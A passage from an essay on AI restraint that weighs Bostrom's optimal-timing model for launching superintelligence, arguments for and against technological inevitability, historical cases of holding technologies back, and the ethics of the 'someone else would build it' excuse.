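Here p is the risk of catastrophe today and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best policy is to launch immediately. With a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, t comes to about eight months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

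| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety improves very slowly, waiting usually isn't worthwhile, because people die in the meantime while AI gets little safer. When it improves very quickly, a short wait is enough. The longest waits are worthwhile when the risks are high and safety improves fairly slowly.

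The results are very sensitive to the assumptions, including how much to discount the future, which no experiment can determine. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best policy is to launch at once. If people also value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best policy is to wait 29 years. If, in addition, life after a successful launch would be twice as good as it is now, the best policy is again to launch at once.

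Bostrom's simplifying assumption of a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year also overstates the harm of short delays. It implies more than 200 million deaths in the first year, over three times as many as his figure of 170,000 a day. If the initial risk is 20%, a year's delay would have to cut it by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile under his assumption, but only by about half a point using the actual death rate in that year.

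In his later models, Bostrom separates the time it takes to develop such a system from any pause before people deploy it. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can examine it and use it in their work. In many of these models, the best policy is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is still restraint, but it comes much later than most campaigners want. It also depends on whether researchers can study the system safely before its release. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, and a company that uses the system for its own work may already have lost much of the protection a pause offers.

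Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. An early pause might achieve nothing and make people unwilling to try again. Work might move to less careful developers. Computers and methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. A temporary halt could also become permanent. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### What the sum leaves out

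The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), is appalled by Bostrom's paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One of his objections is that it counts only people who are already alive. In a forum discussion of the paper, a reader complained that the conclusion depends on this assumption and that few people would realise how much. Someone replied that voters and governments usually take an even narrower view and care little about people in other countries. That may be true, but it does little to justify the assumption. Bostrom himself says that he left out other important considerations, including the interests of future generations.

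Counting future people makes extinction far worse, but it doesn't justify waiting forever, because humanity could also die out from other causes in the meantime. If those causes carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and AI would remove them, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. A similar earlier analysis, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more. This is worrying if the people who decide are thinking of their own lifespans.

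Häggström also objects that the public hasn't been asked, and he would want the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of extinction in return for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. Leaving consent out of the calculation is a serious omission, but requiring it for building and not for waiting treats the two choices unequally. A healthy majority could vote to wait for decades, to the detriment of people who are dying now, and Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from speed.

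The philosopher Hans Jonas would have objected to the gamble itself. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he argued that traditional ethics dealt mostly with people nearby and effects that came soon. Modern technology can affect the whole planet for centuries, so he proposed a duty to act in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He thought we should give a threatening forecast more weight than a promising one when a technology might end human life or destroy what makes it human.

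Jonas's reason was that people may not stake what isn't theirs. We risk other people's interests a little whenever we drive, but he held that nobody has the right to stake the existence of humanity. He thought leaders could take extreme risks to save their people from destruction, but not merely to improve a life that was already tolerable. Like Bostrom's argument about the urn, his argument starts from the power of technology and doesn't depend on artefacts carrying values.

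Bostrom's comparison with surgery suggests that we are already in an emergency. That is true of each of us individually, since everyone now alive will otherwise die, but less true of humanity, which has survived the death of every previous generation. A surgeon's mistake also kills only one patient, whereas developing AI would have a single outcome for all eight billion people.

Bostrom could answer that nuclear war or an engineered disease may destroy humanity if AI doesn't help to prevent it. If so, Jonas's rule gives no clear guidance, because there are threatening forecasts on both sides. This is a strong objection to giving up AI altogether, but a weaker one to a delay of two or three years, unless those other dangers are very great or AI would quickly reduce them.

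### Does the encyclical address the right danger?

Jonas's rule applies only if AI could threaten humanity as a whole, and critics complain that Leo hardly considers this. *What the Pope got wrong* (2026), in the AI publication Transformer, calls the encyclical "woefully dated" and compares it to a 2022 paper on AI ethics because of its attention to bias, water use and control of data. Leo never discusses artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever a human mind can) or the catastrophes that leading scientists fear from it, although the Vatican's note of January 2025 had discussed both.

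Mowshowitz attributes the omission to paragraph 99, where Leo writes that AI systems merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence and do not understand what they produce. Mowshowitz argues that someone who thinks this will see only "relatively mundane" dangers and won't ask what happens when AI is much cleverer than people. That may explain the omission, but it doesn't excuse it, because Leo could have kept his view of the mind and still warned of catastrophe, just as a virus can kill millions without understanding anything.

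Leo admits in paragraph 98 that any statement about AI may quickly go out of date. One reader of Transformer defended him, arguing that nobody knows whether progress will continue or level off, and that exaggerated-sounding warnings can backfire. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) rejects a similar reason for dismissing the danger, that we can't yet conceive of superintelligence. Viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real risk. The comparison shows that an unfamiliar danger can be real, but it doesn't show that this one is likely.

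People who disagree about AI often disagree about how much evidence a precaution requires. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found 19 optimistic chains and 13 pessimistic ones on this question. In one optimistic chain, superintelligence may be centuries away, so acting now would probably make little difference, people in the future could deal with it better, and other problems are more urgent. This reasoning is reasonable if the premise is true, but a company that expects to build superintelligence within a few years cannot rely on it.

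The harms Leo does discuss, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and overreliance on machines, are serious. But better design, regulation and slower adoption could reduce most of them while research continues. Anyone who wants frontier developers to slow the growth of capabilities needs evidence of more serious dangers than these.

### Alternatives to slowing down

A developer that finds a bad value in its model can change direction without losing much time. Acemoglu's proposal that companies build tools to help workers instead of machines to replace them is a change of direction, and so is Floridi's advice to correct harmful designs. Changing direction is usually the best answer to a bias or a badly chosen goal, but it works less well when the danger comes from a general ability. A model that is good at biology may be able to help both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist, and training it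 to refuse the terrorist protects people only as long as it keeps refusing.

Another approach is to make society better able to absorb harm and recover from it, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A hospital that keeps offline backups, for instance, can recover from a cyberattack whether a person or an AI model carried it out. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions are slow to adopt new methods. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty about AI a policy goal.

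Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, whose main harms are familiar ones such as inequality. For example, a licence that only three companies could afford would give those three more power. Capabilities have grown very quickly since their essay appeared in April 2025, but this doesn't refute their prediction, which is largely about adoption. The greater difficulty is that resilience, though a good response to many grey balls, would be of little use against a black one, because it helps only with disasters that leave enough people and institutions to recover.

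Even if every possible technology will arrive eventually, society can also try to reduce harm by developing defences before the dangers they protect against, such as a vaccine before a virus. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom calls this differential technological development. He would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy isn't worth making bombs easier to build. He would speed up work on monitoring disease outbreaks.

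This requires people to recognise dangerous inventions in advance, which they could not do if every invention came as a complete surprise. It also does not solve the problem where attack is permanently easier than defence. With AI, a single advance often helps both sides, so developers may have to control who gets it first. Suppose a new model is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Its developer could give the people who maintain important programs access three months before everyone else. Research would continue at full speed, but delaying the general release by three months would still be a form of restraint.

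## Can a technology be held back at all?

The fourth step of the argument for restraint is that the makers of AI are able to hold back. Any company can delay a release by three months, but the argument may require much more than that. The step would fail if technologies arrive whatever anyone decides, and technological determinists believe something close to this.

### The case for inevitability

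The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave one of the most sweeping versions of the view that technology can't be held back in his 1954 book *The Technological Society*. *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* (van de Poel, 2020) describes Ellul as seeing technology as an autonomous force that represents efficiency above all. Ellul thought that once people can measure which of two methods gets more done with less, picking one is no more a real choice than saying which of two numbers is larger. A weaver who prefers a slower loom loses her customers to one who uses a faster loom. Efficiency can therefore displace custom, craft and beauty even though nobody decided that it should.

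In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the American economist Robert Heilbroner argued for a narrower claim, that societies which develop their means of production all pass through the same stages in the same order, from the hand mill to the steam mill, then to hydroelectric and finally nuclear power. As evidence, he pointed out that several people often make the same discovery at once, that technology advances in small steps, and that experts can roughly predict what it will be able to do decades ahead. He explained the order by the time a society needs to accumulate skills and capital. Hero of Alexandria built a toy steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one requires large iron cylinders cast with some accuracy, which only a society with a metalworking industry can make.

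Some technologies can't be built until others exist, which is why nobody could build a power station in 1500. But having the earlier technology doesn't make the later one inevitable. Italy had mastered electricity and built reactors before a referendum in 1987 led it to give up nuclear power.

Lists of simultaneous inventions make the case look stronger. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, collected 148 inventions that more than one person had made independently at about the same time. At least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway independently. Given railways and electric motors, Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly 2010). The sociologist Robert Merton thought that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed a special explanation. Merton (1963) noted that the idea of multiple discovery had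 itself come up repeatedly among historians, inventors, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists.

The lists show that few inventors are indispensable. If Alexander Graham Bell had given up on the telephone in 1876, Elisha Gray could still have developed it. Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design on the same day as Bell's. But the lists don't show what would happen if everyone held back, because all these rivals were trying to succeed. They also include only inventions that somebody made, so we can't use them to estimate how many possible inventions nobody made. Kevin Kelly, who believes that technologies are inevitable, concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that a convincing proof would require running history more than once.

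In *The Future of Humanity*, Nick Bostrom conjectures that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will in the very long run gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He calls this the "technological completion conjecture". Funding decisions may change the order in which technologies arrive, but he argues that as instruments and knowledge improve, a neglected technology becomes so easy to develop that even a tiny effort will produce it. He compares this to a traveller who may be anywhere an hour after setting out but will predictably have reached her destination after five.

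Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved the conjecture. It would be false if some capability were too difficult ever to achieve, or if people could develop a technology but never did. The second possibility is what supporters of permanent restraint hope for, so the conjecture can't be used as evidence against them. It also includes no dates, and Bostrom adds that having a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it. Someone could accept the conjecture and still think people can hold a dangerous technology back for a century.

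The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, think people have much less influence over technology. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put up barriers, they argue, but the water will still reach the valley floor. They estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

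They argue that the fair test is a technology that quickly gives its owners an overwhelming advantage they can't get in another way. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop them. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption by classing it as a munition, but its efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. They say the obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning, don't meet this test. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did the same job for a similar price. Human cloning would take decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage, so a single generation's abstinence proves little.

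AI that can do entire jobs would pass this test. Someone still has to push a better vacuum cleaner, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Companies and countries that refused such machines would fall behind those that adopted them. If this is right, Daron Acemoglu's hope that developers will build tools to help workers can be fulfilled only temporarily. Barnett and colleagues want full automation sooner because they expect it to bring enormous wealth and cures that greatly lengthen people's lives.

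Their argument is strongest against people who want to give up a profitable technology forever. It is much weaker against people who want to slow one down, because they accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. Even if the technology eventually arrives, a delay can give people years to prepare.

### How much people can steer

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker rejected the idea that technologies follow a path of their own. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), they used the history of the bicycle to show how different groups can see the same object differently, which they called interpretative flexibility. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists some of the groups concerned with the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, including its makers, athletic young men, women cyclists and people who disliked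 cycling. The same machine could seem thrilling to a young man and dangerous to someone else, and each view suggested a different improvement.

The disagreement ended in what Pinch and Bijker call closure, when the important groups came to regard the problem as solved. *The Social Construction*, a set of American university course notes, describes how this happened with the air-filled tyre. John Dunlop meant it to reduce vibration, but many people found it ugly and impractical, and racing cyclists didn't mind vibration. The tyre won acceptance when it turned out to be faster, which wasn't the purpose Dunlop had designed it for. By about 1898 people took it for granted, along with the diamond-shaped frame.

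The history of the bicycle is good evidence that the details of a technology remain open for some time, but weaker evidence that people could have decided against bicycles, or against fast ones. Van de Poel notes that the social construction approach seems to give no independent role to what is technically feasible. Air tyres won races because of how rubber and air behave, regardless of what people thought of them. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a friendly critique, adds that researchers using the approach need to pay more attention to the economic and organisational structures that influence design. Women cyclists in the 1870s, for instance, had opinions about bicycles but little say over which ones the factories made.

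Heilbroner himself left room for choice. He called his position "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James, and wrote that the rewards a society offers help determine where technology advances. For example, French and then English manufacturers introduced interchangeable parts, but the method failed to catch on in either country for lack of government interest or demand. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Heilbroner thought technology seemed most like an independent force in societies that had unleashed it but had few means of controlling it, and would keep seeming so until public control was much greater. His essay is therefore partly an argument for control, which determinists say is futile.

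Van de Poel prefers the view that technology and society shape each other and neither determines the outcome. He connects it to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, too many people and institutions depend on it. One response is to try harder to predict a technology's effects. Van de Poel suggests another: delay the point at which the technology becomes hard to change, and use the time to experiment. This argument for pacing holds even if nobody can stop a technology for good.

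Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, attacks the Mechanize essay in *Technocalvinism*. He points to the Aztecs, who put wheels on toys but never built carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals suited to pulling carts, but Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas used llamas as pack animals even though llamas can pull carts. If defenders answer that carts reached the Americas in the end, he says, then no evidence could count against the essay's theory.

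The theory can't be tested as Barnett and colleagues state it. They could make it testable by saying in advance which technologies offer a quick and overwhelming advantage, and how soon somebody must build them for the theory to hold. Otherwise, whenever a technology is abandoned, they can say it never offered enough of an advantage.

Drago's better example is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power long before either could compete with coal, and now both can. Barnett and colleagues are probably right that a technology is easier to give up when there is a substitute. But people created this substitute on purpose, partly because they wanted to burn less coal.

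### Who gains from calling it inevitable

The Mechanize essay ends by inviting readers to help speed up the inevitable, and mentions that the company is hiring software engineers. Drago thinks the two are connected, because skilled people are scarce and are more likely to join a project if they believe that refusing would change nothing. The invitation doesn't contradict the company's view that people can affect when automation comes but not whether it does. But Drago's point makes engineers' decisions more important than the image of a stream suggests. Drago has an interest too, because he wants the same talented people to build tools that help workers.

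MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* makes a similar complaint about professional forecasters, who earn lecture fees and book contracts by telling the public what is coming. It also gives an example of how the word "inevitable" can hide a struggle for influence. Household refrigerators could have run on gas, and the article attributes the success of electric motors to the electricity industry's power over consumers' choices.

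People who profit from claiming that AI can't be held back may still be right. The more serious worry is that the claim can help make itself true. Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, by an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, describes how people in many fields are now told to learn to use AI or be left out of the future. A legislator who believes AI can't be held back has little reason to draft a law restricting it, and if enough legislators believe this, no such law will pass.

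Belief in inevitability also implies that scientists and engineers bear little responsibility for what they invent, as does belief in neutrality. Oberdiek (1990), in *Technology*, contrasts the two. On the first view, nobody controls technology, because it follows blind laws of its own. On the second, people control it completely, but only the end users do, because technology itself is neutral.

Oberdiek rejects both Ellul's theory and the view that technology is neutral. He says Ellul's theory seems to explain so much that it explains nothing, and that it treats technology as though it were a person. He argues that technologies are not neutral because they embody the values of particular people, institutions or classes.

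Milder forms of the two views can be combined. A developer may say that powerful AI is coming whatever the company does, and also that customers will decide whether it does good or harm. These statements are consistent, and together they cover both the development of AI and its use. But they need separate answers, because whether a model carries its maker's values is a different question from whether anyone could have stopped it. The claim that a rival would have built the same thing is a further argument, since it could be true of one company even if all of them together were free to stop.

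### Six attempts at restraint

People have tried to hold back several technologies, with mixed results.

| Technology | Who held back | What they gave up | How it was enforced | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | Molecular biologists, from 1974 | Some experiments for several months, then work without agreed precautions | Peer pressure, then conditions on US government grants | The pause ended in 1975, and the rules relaxed within a few years |
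| Human cloning | Most scientists and many governments, since the late 1990s | The birth of cloned children | National laws and professional norms, with no worldwide treaty | Apparently yes |
| Heritable gene editing | Most geneticists and many governments | The birth of children with edited genes that they could pass on | National laws and professional norms | He Jiankui broke the norm in 2018, but it survived |
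| Biological weapons | The United States from 1969, and the parties to a treaty in force since 1975 | Developing, making and storing the weapons | A treaty without routine inspections | The Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale |
| Mirror life | A group of 38 scientists, from 2024 | Creating mirror-image bacteria | Persuasion of scientists and funders | Too early to tell |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, in 2019 | Immediate release of its largest language model | The company's own decision | Nine months |

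People most often hold up the biologists' pause as a model. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes for toxins or new antibiotic resistance into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the risk. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar precautions mandatory for the researchers it funded.

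This was easy because the field was small, its leaders knew each other, most of them depended on the same public money, and they had to pause for only a few months. The feared accidents didn't happen, and within a few years companies were using the technique to make human insulin. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that competitors can agree to a short pause and use it to write safety rules, but not that they would give up something valuable for good.

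Human cloning has been off limits for much longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and in 2018 a Chinese team reported cloning monkeys by the same method. A religious sect's company claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but offered no proof, and nobody has credibly shown one since. The reply from Barnett and colleagues is somewhat persuasive here, because a cloned child would bring its makers little besides notoriety.

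One scientist was enough to break the norm on gene editing. In November 2018, He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Other scientists did not rush to follow him, but in 2025 American start-ups announced that they were researching embryo editing, so the norm may face a harder test. A norm can survive an occasional breach if each one harms only a few people, but it would be little use against a technology that could cause a catastrophe the first time somebody built it.

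The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how a ban can fail when a technology has military value and nobody can check compliance. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they added little for a country that had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union helped found the treaty banning them, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Even so, most countries appear to have complied with the treaty.

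The scientists who warned about mirror life acted before anyone could make it. Many molecules in living things have a left-handed or right-handed form, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024 the scientists argued that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and that its natural enemies might be unable to attack it. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells, and they gave up research they cared about. But no customers or factories depended on that research yet, and the scientists thought the first mirror bacterium was at least a decade away.

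GPT-2 is the closest of these cases to today's AI. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model, which could write fairly convincing paragraphs, and said it would publish only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce spam and fake news. It then released larger versions in stages. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the largest version, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers some time to study the model, but the copy shows how little control OpenAI had over the technology once others knew it worked.

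### How typical are these cases?

Six examples could easily mislead, since people tend to remember the famous ones. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, lists others in *Paths Untaken* (2022), including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and OGAS, an early Soviet plan for a kind of internet. He also responds to Mechanize's favourite example, nuclear weapons. Between 31 and 38 countries started or considered a programme to build them, and most abandoned it. This shows that individual governments can turn down even a weapon of overwhelming power, but not that the world can, because some of those countries relied on an ally's nuclear weapons and several others kept their own.

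Maas argues that we underestimate how often people hold technologies back. Weapons that were built are well documented, but a decision not to build one may be recorded only in an archive, or not at all. Historians may also assume, sometimes correctly, that an abandoned project could never have worked. But Maas finds a few cases in which governments seem to have stopped because of risks, treaties or public pressure.

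People who look for cases of restraint are also likely to count too many. Some of Maas's cases involve no concern about harm. For centuries English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas suggests that electric cars lost their early share of the American market because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time explain the loss at least as well. Maas has said that his longer survey contains about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more investigation.

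Nobody knows how many serious temptations people have faced. If they had resisted 160, restraint would be normal if there had been 200 temptations, but very rare if there had been 20,000. The survey is enough to refute the claim that restraint never happens, but not to estimate how likely it is.

The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts only cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others, which excludes the sawmills. Jeffrey Heninger studied three possible cases for the group, and its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) draws lessons from them.

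Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, is one technology that has been held back. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, yet scientists and campaigners have prevented almost all experiments. Another is nuclear power, where regulation made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. A third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that not using such trials for COVID-19 led to 100,000 to a million deaths and the loss of trillions of dollars.

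If these figures are even roughly right, people can resist very large temptations. But AI Impacts points out that the benefits would mostly have gone to the public, which seriously weakens this argument. Pfizer could not have charged everyone whose life an earlier vaccine would have saved. A company may find it fairly easy to give up a trillion dollars in benefits when most of them would go to others.

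The same cases give reason to doubt that restraint is always good. Challenge trials might have saved many people, and the AI Impacts author thinks public support for the present rules on nuclear safety is "gravely mistaken". Regulators are blamed much more for approving something harmful than for blocking something useful, so they tend to be cautious whether or not caution is right.

Restraint can also reinforce itself. Builders of nuclear plants were learning to make them more cheaply until about 1970. When orders fell, they learned more slowly, and the plants stayed expensive. Opponents of geoengineering experiments object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, which would itself take experiments. Restraint can end suddenly. In 2006 the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on studying geoengineering, and within two years the number of papers on it had grown more than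 twentyfold.

### What is different about AI

AI has been held back before, for reasons other than fear. Maas notes that earlier computers and funding suited programs built from explicit rules, and that this may have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's models, by decades. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave up a ten-year programme to build "machines that think". Those decisions were easy because the technology didn't yet work very well.

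AI is now far more profitable. Maas finds that restraint is more likely when a project takes a long time, may never pay off, and has nothing to sell along the way. A nuclear-powered aircraft earns nothing until it flies, while an AI company sells each generation of its models and can spend the money on the next. Much of the value of AI also goes to whoever owns the product, unlike the benefits of clean air, which everyone shares. Scientists could stop work on mirror life before an industry had formed, but AI already has a large industry, and many people have built their careers in it.

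Models are also easy to copy. A finished model is a file, so a thief or a customer with access to the parameters can duplicate it in hours, whereas a country that wants a bomb has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium. Training a new frontier model is much harder, because it takes far more computing than the two graduates needed in 2019 and few organisations can afford it. Restraint is therefore more practical before a company trains a model than after it has published one.

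The military value of AI makes governments less willing to hold back, and less willing to trust rivals who say they are holding back. Nixon could renounce biological weapons without depending on Soviet honesty, because he still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A government that expected AI to decide future wars would have no such reassurance, so it would want proof that its rivals were complying. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme showed how much a state could hide when a treaty had no inspectors.

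AI Impacts adds that most past dangers grew with the number of things people built. Someone worried about nuclear waste will think two power stations are about twice as bad as one, so a rule that prevents most of them from being built prevents most of the harm. But if a single AI system could threaten the whole world, even rules that worked as well as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

The data centres that train frontier models are difficult to hide from regulators because they are large and full of specialised chips. But AI Impacts warns that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors would therefore have to find out what its chips were computing, whereas they could recognise a half-built reactor from the outside.

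## Is restraint pointless if someone else will build it?

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, left Google in May 2023 and began warning about its dangers. He told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". *Should AI Development Be Stopped?* (Silk, 2023) says Hinton also seemed to think a halt was impractical because companies and countries are already competing.

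Spelled out, the excuse is the replaceability argument:

1. If I refuse to build this, someone else will build it just as soon and make it just as dangerous.
2. So my refusal changes nothing.
3. Building something is wrong only if it leaves the world worse off than refusing would.
4. So it is not wrong for me to build it.

The claim that someone else will do the same thing just as soon is rarely exactly true. Hinton may be right that others would have developed neural networks, but most AI researchers neglected them for decades, and without him the work might have taken longer. The effect of refusing a job depends on how differently a replacement would act. The project may slow down if an exceptionally able engineer refuses, but if she is exceptionally cautious, someone reckless may take her place.

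### George and the weapons laboratory

The British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist named George in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished his doctorate, but his health is poor and he can't find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older man tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to a young chemist with no such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

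George therefore has a better excuse than Hinton's. Taking the job would help his family and might also slow the research. A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much happiness they produce, will think it obvious that he should accept, but Williams thinks this answer is wrong.

Williams objects to what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. On that view, George would be as responsible for the other chemist's zealous work as for his own. Williams holds that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. He thinks it is absurd to expect George to drop commitments he has built his life around whenever other people's plans make that the efficient thing to do, and he calls this demand an attack on George's integrity.

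Integrity doesn't always outweigh the consequences, however. In Williams's companion case, a traveller, Jim, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free the others if Jim will shoot one. Williams supposes that Jim should probably accept, though he denies that this is obvious. One plausible difference is that Jim can be almost certain of saving nineteen people, who are standing in front of him and begging him to do it, while George has only the older man's guess about a stranger. A researcher who joins an AI company to keep out somebody worse is usually in George's position, since she seldom knows who else would have got the job or what that person would have done.

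Williams shows that not wanting to make a weapon is different from not wanting the weapon to exist. The replaceability argument doesn't address the objection of someone who simply doesn't want to make it. But Williams doesn't show that George does any good by refusing, and George's wife and children will suffer because he refuses.

### How often does a refusal change nothing?

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examines the excuse that one's action makes no difference in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He defends the view that only consequences matter. As Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains, this commits him to accepting the excuse whenever it is true. He argues that such cases are rarer than people think.

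Suppose a scientist turns down a job in a chemical weapons laboratory. She can look for more useful research that the person who takes the job might never have done. Her colleagues may think a little less of weapons work because someone they respect has refused it, and she can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If she instead took the job intending to work as slowly as possible, she would have to deceive people every day, and Glover doubts that people can easily confine such a habit to one part of their lives.

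Some of these effects reinforce themselves, as when people start selling a currency and others lose confidence and sell too. Glover calls this a spiral, and resignations from a company might work the same way. Williams had already doubted such effects. In a passage that also appears in *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridgement for students, he says that George's position isn't public enough to set a precedent. Glover admits that an obscure scientist with a large family might have good reason to take the job, but adds that it could matter enormously if someone like Bertrand Russell broke ranks. The heads of frontier AI developers are much more like Russell than like George, so they have less right than anyone else in AI to call themselves replaceable.

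Glover is less patient with the wish to keep one's own hands clean. He names this attitude after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. If Jim said he couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would think an admirable trait had too strong a hold on him. But if Jim said he had read an interesting article by Williams and meant to keep his integrity even though nineteen more people would die, he would remind Glover of the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who kicks other sinners away from the onion that is pulling her out of a lake of fire. This criticism is persuasive about Jim but less so about George, because nobody can say whether George's refusal would harm any strangers.

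### Many hands

Researchers, managers, investors, chip makers and customers all contribute to a frontier model, and each can say that their contribution was small and that someone else would have supplied it. This is the problem of many hands, in which so many people share the responsibility that nobody seems to bear it. Kagan (2011) describes the general structure, where the results are bad if enough people act in a certain way, yet it seems to make no difference what any one of them does.

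Glover answers with an example in which a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl, which contains a hundred beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, although the villagers are just as hungry as after the first raid. Glover infers that when a harm is a matter of degree, each person who contributes to it is responsible for a fraction of it, even one too small to notice.

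A small fraction of a large harm can still be large. Suppose a company's work adds one percentage point to the risk of human extinction, and an employee contributes a thousandth of that work. Her share is 0.00001 of about 8.2 billion lives, or 82,000 expected deaths. This assumes that the company does add to the risk. If a rival would have done exactly the same work, she again has the excuse that someone else would have caused the same harm.

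People can help to cause something without making a difference to whether it happens. If ten soldiers shoot a prisoner and any one bullet would have killed him, each can truthfully say that holding fire would not have saved him, but it doesn't follow that nobody killed him. Katz, in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, argues similarly that someone who buys a product helps to cause the wrongs behind it, even when so many others buy it that the wrongs would have happened anyway. This doesn't settle how much such a small contribution matters, but it does show that "someone else would have done it" is a different defence from "I had nothing to do with it".

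### Refusing or joining to reduce harm

People who object to a technology often have to choose between staying out and taking part to make it less harmful. Prospect's *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023) compares AI with prison architecture. In 2020, after a campaign that began in 2003, the American Institute of Architects banned its members from designing spaces for executions or prolonged solitary confinement. Opponents of the ban could argue that such spaces will exist anyway, and that people who care less about human rights will now design them.

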